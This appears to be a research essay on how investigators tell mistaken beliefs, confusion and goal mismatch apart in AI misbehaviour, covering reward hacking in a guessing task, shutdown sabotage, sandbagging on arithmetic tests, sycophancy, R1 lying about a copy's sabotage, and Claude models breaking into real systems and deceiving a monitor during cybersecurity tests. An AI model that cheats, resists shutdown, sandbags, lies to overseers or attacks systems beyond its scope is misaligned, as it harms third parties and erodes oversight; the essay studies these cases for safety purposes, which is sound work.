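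In another test, they asked Kimi to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics in general, and gave it some problems to check its progress. Kimi often wrote the answers to those problems into the prompt. When the harness made it state after every turn whether it risked doing this, Kimi stopped. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. However, Kimi also learned from the question that somebody cared about this, so a model that had been cheating knowingly might have stopped too.

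### Asking a model about its own cheating

Aditya and Gerson, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, studied a case of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the task's designer didn't intend. The model had to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 within 15 guesses. After each wrong guess, a program gave a hint to go higher or lower, but the hint was wrong 30% of the time. The program's source code revealed which file held the number.

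Honest success was unlikely. An answer that is right with probability 0.7 carries at most

1 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.12 bits

of information. Fifteen answers carry about 1.8 bits, while identifying one number among 1,024 takes 10. (A correct guess gets a reliable reply, which helps slightly.) Kimi K2 Thinking read the file in 76.8% of runs. It cheated less as the feedback became more reliable, but still did so in 8.1% of runs when the feedback was always right and an ordinary search would have succeeded.

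The researchers then asked Kimi about what it had done. In the same conversation, it called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases. When they presented the behaviour in a new conversation for Kimi to assess from the outside, it never called it legitimate. Kimi could therefore recognise the cheating, so ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation.

These answers don't show what Kimi was thinking when it opened the file. A model would call the shortcut legitimate afterwards if it had sincerely convinced itself, but also if it had cheated knowingly and was defending itself. In another version, the researchers posed as security auditors who had no logs and would disqualify models with illegitimate solutions. Kimi lied in 4 of 20 cases, saying that it had used binary search. This suggests that it recognised the problem by then, but the threat also gave it a new reason to lie. The researchers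 accept that their questions measure Kimi's judgement on reflection, not its intentions at the time.

The researchers studied the decision itself by resampling, which means re-running a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript to see what its next actions depend on. Kimi K2.5, a newer model, cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers had it continue from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of those six runs, it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. That paragraph didn't mention cheating, but it focused on the rules of the exercise and what they allowed.

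A fixed desire to pass by any means doesn't easily explain why one paragraph had such a large effect. Kimi K2 Thinking's runs also split early into a group that mostly cheated and a group that rarely did, depending on how much the model had reasoned about the test rather than the problem. Whatever objective led to the cheating seems to have started to guide the model during the run. If so, a single cheating rate combines two quite different kinds of run.

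### The dispute over shutdown

A test by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, set off the best-known disagreement about this kind of evidence. In the test, an agent works through simple mathematics problems and is told partway through that requesting the next one will shut it down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction in the prompt not to interfere.

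Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment and varied what they told Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes as a surprise | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
| The prompt adds that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
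| The prompt also says that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original prompt, with shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Palisade's, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while DeepMind counted as a failure any action other than immediately requesting the next problem, including harmless ones such as submitting the answers early.

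DeepMind argues that Gemini failed to comply because the user had told it both to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, without saying which came first. Gemini's reasoning supports this. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. It also wondered whether getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle, in 33% of the failures after a surprise notice and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after a warning.

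The last row of the table is the best evidence against a desire to survive. A model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist shutdown after finishing its work as before, but Gemini didn't resist once its work was done. The threat of replacement is a less informative test because the prompt had already put shutdown above everything else, and a strong habit of following instructions could hide a weak desire to survive.

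DeepMind's clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which never avoided shutdown in 500 runs each. With no cases in n independent runs, the true rate of shutdown avoidance could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, which is 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model.

Palisade had also tried clarifying its instructions, but some models still resisted. Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's.

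The two groups nevertheless agree on the main cause. A Palisade researcher wrote that the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never attributed it to a general wish to survive. DeepMind's results do not rule out a mild preference against shutdown, but its researchers think the environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

DeepMind's researchers and their critics disagree more about how reassuring this is. The researchers see a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, and consider a model safer if developers can control its priorities through the prompt than if it carries an unwanted goal from task to task. Critics reply that the model resisted because being shut down would have stopped it from reaching its goal, and that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. An agent could repeat that reasoning in every new task without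 any lasting wish to survive, and developers can't write a specific exception for each harmful step it might take. The results are compatible with both positions. The episode clearly shows an agent giving the wrong priority to one of its user's instructions. It would be a goal mismatch only if the agent kept doing this once it understood the correct order of priority.

### Low scores

An agent that scores badly on a test may lack the ability or may be sandbagging. The simplest way to tell which is to change the consequences of the score, since a model that can't do arithmetic will do badly whatever they are.

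Aditya and Gerson used this check on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They adapted a test from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The model has to answer ten easy arithmetic questions. According to a document it finds, if it scores above 50%, the developers won't deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a score below 50% had the bad consequences, R1 scored low in only 5 of 432 runs, which shows it could do the arithmetic.

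This check works only if the model believes the stated consequences and cares about them. Another approach is to disturb the network by adding random noise to its weights, the numbers that training has set. Suppose a model would answer correctly with probability A if it tried, and holds back with probability h, in which case it is right only by chance, with probability c. Its expected score is

(1 − h) A + h c

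Noise normally lowers A, the model's accuracy when it tries, but it may also disrupt whatever makes the model hold back, which would lower h, the share of questions on which it does so. If A is 0.9, h is 0.8 and c, the accuracy when holding back, is 0.25, the score is 38%. If noise lowers A to 0.8 and h to 0.3, the score rises to 64%. A model that lacked the skill would have no hidden ability for noise to reveal.

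A higher score after adding noise to a model is evidence that it had the ability, but not that it was underperforming on purpose. For example, the small model that answered yes to every logic question had a badly placed cut-off between yes and no. Noise could shift that cut-off and raise the score even though the model wasn't sandbagging. The test can also miss real sandbagging if the noise damages the skill as quickly as it damages the mechanism that suppresses it.

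Further training tests ability more directly. Under Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, a few correct examples should be enough to restore a skill that a model already has. But an honest model may also improve quickly, for instance because the examples teach it the answer format, so investigators need to run the same training on a model they know to be honest and compare the results.

Investigators often won't know which tests to suspect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method for such cases. It fine-tunes a benign reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. Unusually large differences can point to the conditions that trigger a hidden behaviour. But the method is meant to find backdoors and censorship as well as sandbagging, so investigators would still have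 to find out whether the model was holding back, and why.

### A document that R1 took for an instruction

After showing that R1 could do the arithmetic, Aditya and Gerson asked why it didn't. R1's reasoning showed confusion about what the user wanted, rather than the obvious explanation, a wish to be deployed or to keep its knowledge. According to the prompt, the test would determine whether R1 could be deployed, and according to the document, a high score would prevent deployment. R1 often inferred that it was supposed to score low.

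The researchers made two separate changes to remove this confusion without telling R1 to do its best:

- They removed the sentence about deployment from the prompt, made the document longer, and marked the part about consequences as a note for developers.
- They moved the consequences into a log of deleted text, with a comment that the policy still applied but that the model wasn't supposed to see it during the test.

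After the second change, R1 still had something to lose from a high score, so a model protecting itself would have had the same reason as before to score low. But sandbagging mostly disappeared. The researchers report a final rate of 4.2% in one passage and 6.3% in another, and conclude that a misread instruction explains nearly all of R1's behaviour.

A more obvious change, adding that the researchers wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, worked less well. R1 still scored low in 34.9% of runs. In many of these, it acknowledged the new sentence, then reasoned that it had to fail some questions to be deployed. The researchers take this as a sign that R1 gave more weight to the document than to the clarification. But a model with the goal of being deployed might produce very similar text to justify failing, so the case for confusion rests on the other two changes.

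### Why the R1 result may not apply to o3

The same two changes lowered sandbagging in o3 from 31.6% to zero, and Aditya and Gerson at first wrote that unclear instructions fully explained its behaviour as well. A researcher who had worked on an earlier, more detailed study of o3 disagreed. That study found that o3 acted at least partly to avoid losing deployment or abilities.

His strongest evidence came from varying the consequences of a high score. Across seven versions of the prompt, o3 showed no significant sandbagging when the only consequence was an updated spreadsheet, lost points, or a change in European regulation. It did sandbag when deployment or its own knowledge was at stake.

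Aditya and Gerson's team pointed out a possible flaw. If the prompt mentions deployment, only a consequence about deployment will seem to contradict it and so confuse the model. The critic then produced results from prompts that didn't mention deployment. Under the original consequences, o3's accuracy still fell by 10.6 percentage points with a minimal prompt and by 9.9 points with a prompt that said only that the test measured its capabilities. When the only consequence was the loss of the model's knowledge, accuracy fell by 14.4 points, even though the prompt asked it to do its best. The team agreed that these results answered its objection and said it had worded its conclusion about o3 too strongly.

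The critic also argued that some combination of edits will probably remove almost any bad behaviour, so removing it proves little. The team replied that it had developed the two changes on R1 and then applied them to o3 without adjustment, so it hadn't searched for a version that worked. This answers the objection about searching, but a more basic problem remains. An edit that clarifies the user's wishes can also stop the bad behaviour in a model that wants to be deployed, if the model wants to follow instructions even more.

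The two kinds of experiment are more useful together, because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| What the researchers vary | If the model misread the instruction | If it wants to avoid the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| How clearly the user wants a high score | Sandbagging stops | Sandbagging falls, if the model also values obedience |
| What a high score leads to | Sandbagging continues wherever the document still looks like an instruction | Sandbagging stops when the model has nothing to lose |

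The second row suggests that o3 has a real preference about the consequences, though perhaps a small one. This is uncertain because a document about deployment may look more like a hint from the user than a document about a spreadsheet does. R1's result mainly concerns the first row, and the team agreed that it should also vary the consequences for R1.

### Establishing what a model knows before applying pressure

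The arithmetic test was easy to interpret partly because R1 could obviously do the sums. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, based their experiment on a similar check of whether the model knows the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A model that drops its answer when a user objects may have known the correct answer, or it may never have known it.

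The researchers asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages and recorded whether each answer was right. They then challenged the answer, for example by telling the model that most people disagreed, without suggesting another answer. They called it true sycophancy when a model gave up a correct answer and uninformed deference when it gave up a wrong one. The table shows each as a share of all trials on two sets of questions, TruthfulQA and GlobalMMLU. The last column is calculated from the other two.

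| Model and questions | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Share of abandoned answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 23.4% | 41.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 32.1% | 42.3% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 22.9% | 26.9% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GlobalMMLU | 28.2% | 23.9% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 16.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| GPT 5.4 mini, GlobalMMLU | 18.6% | 14.1% | 57% |

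Simply counting changed answers would hide these differences. It would also treat many improvements as failures, because when models changed a wrong answer, the new one was correct 40% to 45% of the time. Higher accuracy didn't always make a model less likely to give up correct answers. On TruthfulQA, Qwen gave up 64% of its correct answers in English, its most accurate language, but only 10% in Japanese, its least accurate.

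One correct answer is limited evidence that a model knows the answer, because it may have guessed. On questions with four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. Llama scored about 50% on GlobalMMLU, so by this formula it knew about a third of the answers and guessed a third of those it got right. Asking each question several times, as Cheng and colleagues did in their study of tool use, would remove most of the lucky guesses.

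Giving up a correct answer also doesn't show that a model's objective is to please. A user's objection is some evidence of a mistake, so an unsure model may sensibly reconsider. All three models abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. On TruthfulQA, GPT 5.4 mini dropped about 64% of its wrong answers and 21% of its right ones. A model whose only objective was to agree with the user would have dropped both equally often.

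Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rate at which they gave up correct answers by 13 to 33 percentage points, and asking them to work through the question in English helped about as much. An instruction to put accuracy before agreement helped Qwen and GPT but did little for Llama. Presenting the exchange as somebody else's made Llama give up correct answers more often, although it should have had the opposite effect if Llama's goal was to please its own user. For Llama at least, a failure to use what it knew seems more likely than a stable goal of agreeing.

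Pokharel and Agrawal expected informed and uninformed deference to need different remedies, but reasoning worked best for both. Matching the remedy to the type of failure improved on the best single remedy by at most 0.39 points, so the distinction was more useful for understanding the models than for fixing them. This may be because all four remedies changed the prompt, and none could supply knowledge that a model lacked in every language.

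### How a change to the prompt can mislead

A seemingly small edit to a prompt can change more than the investigators intended. To test whether Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the secret-number test because it thought it was being assessed, Aditya and Gerson presented the task as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning showed that the new wording also led it to treat the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. This probably offset part of the reduction, so the drop may understate how much the model's belief that it was being assessed contributed to cheating.

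An edit can also seem to have little effect because the model has other reasons for acting. In another of their tests, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It then found a legal document showing that the company's main customer was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi warned the investors or otherwise revealed the problem. Moving the company's operations to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, but the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3% when the researchers had already removed the main ethical and legal concerns.

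A simple calculation shows that the country may have had the same influence in both cases. Suppose that each reason for speaking up is independent and that any one of them is enough. The chance that the model speaks up is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …

where each p is the chance that one particular reason is enough. If the other reasons give 3% and adding Myanmar raises this to 19%, Myanmar's own p is about 0.165. Adding the same p to a starting rate of 59% gives 66%, very close to the 65% that the researchers observed. An investigator who tests one reason at a time can therefore badly underestimate each of them.

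The model's stated reasons would have been a poor guide here. When it had to justify its edits to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 97% of the runs in which it spoke up, the law in 96% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical problem lowered the rate of speaking up from 65% to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single change. When the researchers made the model rank its motives, it did put human rights first. But it was more likely to speak up to the company's board (88%) than to a reporter (29%) or the company's landlords (11%), so concern for human rights can't have been its only reason.

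Sometimes an agent's reason for acting is hard to guess from the action. In a further test, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had sabotaged an evaluation to hinder work on autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 lied in 46.9% of runs. It lied in only 7.4% when the note came from a human employee who gave the same reason, which suggests that an ethical objection to the weapons was not its main motive. When the researchers re-ran R1's reasoning and rejected every sentence about the note's author being another copy of the model, the rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. They tentatively conclude that R1 was mostly trying to be consistent with its earlier self.

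### From single cases to general tendencies

All of these investigations begin with a behaviour someone has already noticed, which affects what they can show. The Palisade researcher who replied to DeepMind wrote that in his own field, someone who tries enough prompts or edits can produce almost any behaviour in a model or remove it. Readers therefore need to know how long the researchers searched. He wrote that Palisade found shutdown resistance on about the second thing it tried.

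*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which an alarming action turned out to have a more ordinary explanation. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one particular tool, but broke this rule when the tool stopped working. It followed the rule once the prompt explained what to do if that happened. These cases were selected to support the essay's argument, so they show that ordinary explanations are common enough to check for, but not how common they are.

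The essay suggests measuring how the frequency of a behaviour changes across many situations when single runs are hard to interpret. For example, a model might make unsuccessful work look successful because it has a wrong objective or because it lacks ability. Lack of ability is the better explanation if this becomes more common as tasks get harder but doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking. A wrong objective is the better explanation if it becomes more common when nobody is checking or when the model has something to gain. The researchers saw a broadly similar effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often cheated at puzzles however they worded the prompt, but mostly stopped when playing against a human.

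The question may not always have a clear answer. The essay allows that one part of a network could drive an action while another part represents it as wrong. Its researchers avoid this problem by using "motivation" only for a simple factor that helps predict a model's behaviour in many situations.

The researchers also propose testing the method on cases where the cause is known. In one test, a model has to repay a friend using the friend's email address. The first copy of the model follows secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The second copy has no such instructions, but the researchers edit its records afterwards so that the wrong address appears everywhere, as if it had been deceived. Both transcripts then end in the same payment. An investigator who doesn't know which is which should be able to find evidence that the first copy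 misdirected the money on purpose, and conclude that the second did not. The researchers call their version of this test rough, and it covers only whether an investigator can recognise a mistaken belief. A third copy, which had the right address in view and still sent the money to the wrong one, would extend the test to execution failures.

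## Investigations of real incidents

Investigators of real incidents can't design the situation in advance and usually have only a few transcripts. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first attributed this mainly to a mistaken belief, but six weeks later it blamed faults in how the models reasoned and acted.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a configuration error had left the internet open to it, and no prompt specified which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic examined three incidents in depth:

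- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It then broke into an unrelated company's system.

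### From mistaken belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company argued that the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable since the prompt had told them they had no internet access. It was also cautiously encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised a real company.

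Critics outside Anthropic objected that the company could not reliably know what Claude believed. They asked whether it had examined the models' activations, or inserted a sentence saying that the target was real to see whether the attack stopped. They suspected that Claude had come to believe the target was not real because this belief allowed it to continue the task. Mythos 5, for example, had argued that its surroundings must be staged because the date on the systems was 2026. The critics also thought it unfair to compare three models that had faced different situations, and suggested running several models from the same point in each transcript. Others were more reassured, since one model had stopped and Mythos 5 had never concluded that it was on the real internet.

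By September 9, Anthropic had run experiments much like the ones the critics proposed. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions) and recklessness (a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm). It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide its actions.

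Biased reasoning doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations for a bad action. The agent has a false belief, but it holds that belief partly because the belief lets it continue. Correcting the belief may therefore just lead the agent to find another excuse.

### Three readings of Mythos 5's behaviour

Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions. The model was about to commit to its plan at action 67 and published the package at about action 1,400. There are at least three ways to read what it did:

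- It had a mistaken belief, and sincerely thought that the repository was simulated.
- It valued completing the task above avoiding harm, which would be a goal mismatch.
- It accepted limits on what it could attack, but they lost their hold as the run continued. This would be an execution failure.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing separate copies of it the outputs that the model had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had labelled about 1% of them as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%.

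Some of this difference arose because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't seen the prompt's false statement about internet access. A model that trusted the prompt could sensibly take a realistic output for part of a realistic exercise. But enough signs of a real system should have outweighed that trust. A model might start with odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each sign might be twice as likely if the system is real. Seven independent signs would then multiply the odds of a real system by 2⁷, or 128, making it slightly more likely than not. The signs weren't independent, because a replica good enough to produce one would probably produce others, so it would take more than seven. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, yet it became more confident that nothing was real.

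Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The rate had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. A mistaken belief may therefore explain why the model went through with the plan, but doesn't easily explain why it chose the plan. These answers are imperfect evidence because Anthropic found that they depended on the question's wording.

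### Possible harm and certain harm

Anthropic then edited the transcript to make the signs of a real system clearer and re-ran the model for five turns. At action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs with the edit, up from about 11% without it. But the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, roughly the same share as without the edit.

A model that says its target might be real doesn't necessarily think this is likely. In one example, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. Let p be that probability, H the harm if the target is real, and B the value of completing the exercise. An agent that weighs the two should go ahead only if

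B > p H

With p at 5%, completing the exercise would have to be worth more than a twentieth of the harm done by attacking strangers' computers to justify the decision. Few people would value a practice exercise that highly. Mythos 5's decision was therefore reckless even if its stated belief was sincere.

When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In the example, it lowered its estimate from 5% to 1–2% or less without new evidence about the target.

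An unambiguous statement had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original way of publishing the package, though in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model therefore doesn't value the exercise above every kind of harm, but it seems to give too little weight to uncertain harm.

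### A reminder that wore off

Anthropic also inserted a user message that limited the model to the hosts, services and accounts named in its task, then re-ran the model from points close to its harmful actions.

| Turns between the reminder and the model's next action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. It resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their adding task, where a model that had made mistakes became more likely to make more.

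The result supports the idea that instructions lose influence during a run, but the original prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope, so the real run had no such instruction to lose influence. Something less explicit may have lost influence instead. At action 82, Mythos 5 had reasoned that uploading the package to the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable, before deciding that the repository was probably simulated.

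The turns after the reminder also probably came from the original transcript, which had no reminder. If so, the model saw a record of itself ignoring the reminder up to three times, and may have inferred that it didn't apply. Having the model write those turns itself, after the reminder, would show how much of the decline remains.

### Testing the readings against the evidence

In another experiment, Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer about possible harm was a private note that the operators would not read. The share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. A sincere belief shouldn't depend on who will read the answer, so the model may have been holding back some doubts. But Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and the promise of privacy may have suggested to the model that it had something to confess. Anthropic's tools for reading activations also found hints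 of unspoken doubt, but the company considers them inconclusive.

| Finding | Mistaken belief | Task valued above avoiding harm | Instruction losing its hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judged far more outputs real when it saw them alone | Fits, if the model trusted the prompt too much | Fits, if the model favoured interpretations that let it continue | Makes no clear prediction |
| Realism cues changed its statements but not its actions | Fits poorly, unless it still thought a real target very unlikely | Fits | Fits poorly, because the cues were recent |
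| An unambiguous statement stopped the original action | Fits | Fits only if the model discounts uncertain harm | Fits, because the statement was recent |
| The scope reminder worked less well after a few turns | Doesn't explain the decline | Doesn't explain the decline | Fits |
| It admitted possible harm more often in private | Fits poorly | Fits, if it expected an admission to interrupt the task | Doesn't explain it |

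No single reading explains all five findings. A combination explains them better: Mythos 5 gave too much weight to finishing the exercise, interpreted uncertain evidence in favour of continuing, and became harder to redirect once it had started. This is partly a goal mismatch, but a milder one than wanting to attack real organisations.

A comparison with other models suggests the misleading prompt was only part of the cause. Anthropic ran nine models for one turn from action 67 of the same transcript. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while most of the others held back between 53% and 100% of the time. They all had the same prompt and evidence, so something about Mythos 5 made it more likely to go ahead. However, the other models were continuing a transcript they hadn't written, which may have made it easier for them to change course.

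### The same model in a British test

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its cybersecurity tests in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such cases, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

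AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain what happened. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied the question with simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid arguments for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is a knowing-doing gap, and the clearest evidence that a mistaken belief isn't the whole explanation. However, asking may have prompted a judgement that the model didn't make while acting. Models from other companies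 showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was particularly prone to the problem.

Simulated tests are hard to interpret because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, but only after concluding that the environment, or the people and programs in it, were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. A model that attacks whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it often mistakes real environments for simulated ones.

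A model's false justification can also mislead systems that monitor the model. Anthropic gave the transcript of the repository incident to a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

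### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 understood that its target was real. Its reasoning described a real website with real users, and when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time, it also said it had permission to access the company's system. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the practice network could reach the site and the name matched.

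This looks more like a misread instruction than a mistaken belief about whether the target was real. Anthropic re-ran the model after adding different information to the transcript.

| What Anthropic added | Runs in which the model acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
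| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all of the model's remaining actions were limited to reading information. Evidence about permission had a large effect on its behavior, while evidence that the company was real had almost none. A model with an overriding goal of finishing the exercise would have responded less to the notice.

Opus 4.7 was still reckless. When Anthropic asked the model what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. By the calculation used for Mythos 5, going ahead made sense only if the exercise was worth more than a quarter of the harm. The model questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of the re-runs.

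When Anthropic asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. This shows that it could reach the right conclusion with help. But the question strongly suggested the answer, so the concession is weak evidence that the model knew this during the attack.

### The research model that stopped

The internal research model did more than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. After losing its target, it used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy of the model, shown each piece alone, labelled 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

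The model's actions followed its stated beliefs fairly closely. Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it had recognised a real company, varying the statement that began its reasoning. It stopped attacking in every run that began with a statement that the situation was real, and in none that began with a statement that the internet was simulated. This is consistent with the model having attacked because of a mistaken belief, although that belief came from biased reasoning. An equally explicit statement also stopped Mythos 5's original plan, so the contrast between the two models is smaller than it first appears.

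Without any added statement, the research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the stop that had encouraged Anthropic in July was partly luck. If every ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Anthropic also ran eight other models from the same point. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time, Mythos 5 stopped less than 1% of the time, and the other six never stopped.

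The research model gave up readily when its instructions allowed it. After Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A model whose overriding goal was to get the hidden data would have kept looking. Its persistence under the original instructions may instead have come partly from a belief that it had to continue.

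A fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied in less detail, suggests the same conclusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. The model eventually broke into an outside system, which it mistook for part of the exercise.

### A learned habit or a convenient belief

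Mythos 5 may have learned to assume that its surroundings are simulated. Many of its training environments were simulations, so the assumption was often correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, it used the assumption to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive actions. Most of these episodes were computer tasks, and in some the intended solution wasn't available.

Such a habit would produce mistaken beliefs even in a model that had no goal of continuing. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a task in which being in a simulation is a reason to stop, for instance because the user wants data only from live systems. A model with the habit would still conclude that it was in a simulation and would stop, while a model that believes whatever lets it continue would find reasons to think the system was real.

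One of Anthropic's training experiments suggests that the bias is connected to persistence. The company took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of Anthropic's environments of this kind present an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. The average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same midway version, scored 4.1. But the added environments were varied, so the experiment doesn't show which kind lowered the score.

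### Independent checks

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and used language models to classify most of the results. In September, it announced that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, would investigate all four incidents. METR would have wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026.

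In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and an outside contractor examined a different incident, in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that report.

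Outsiders may find it hard to check the incident findings, judging by a METR report on another topic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Collections of incidents

Detailed investigations of a few incidents can't show how common each fault is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It accompanies a report on risks from AI companies' internal agents, which METR published in May 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

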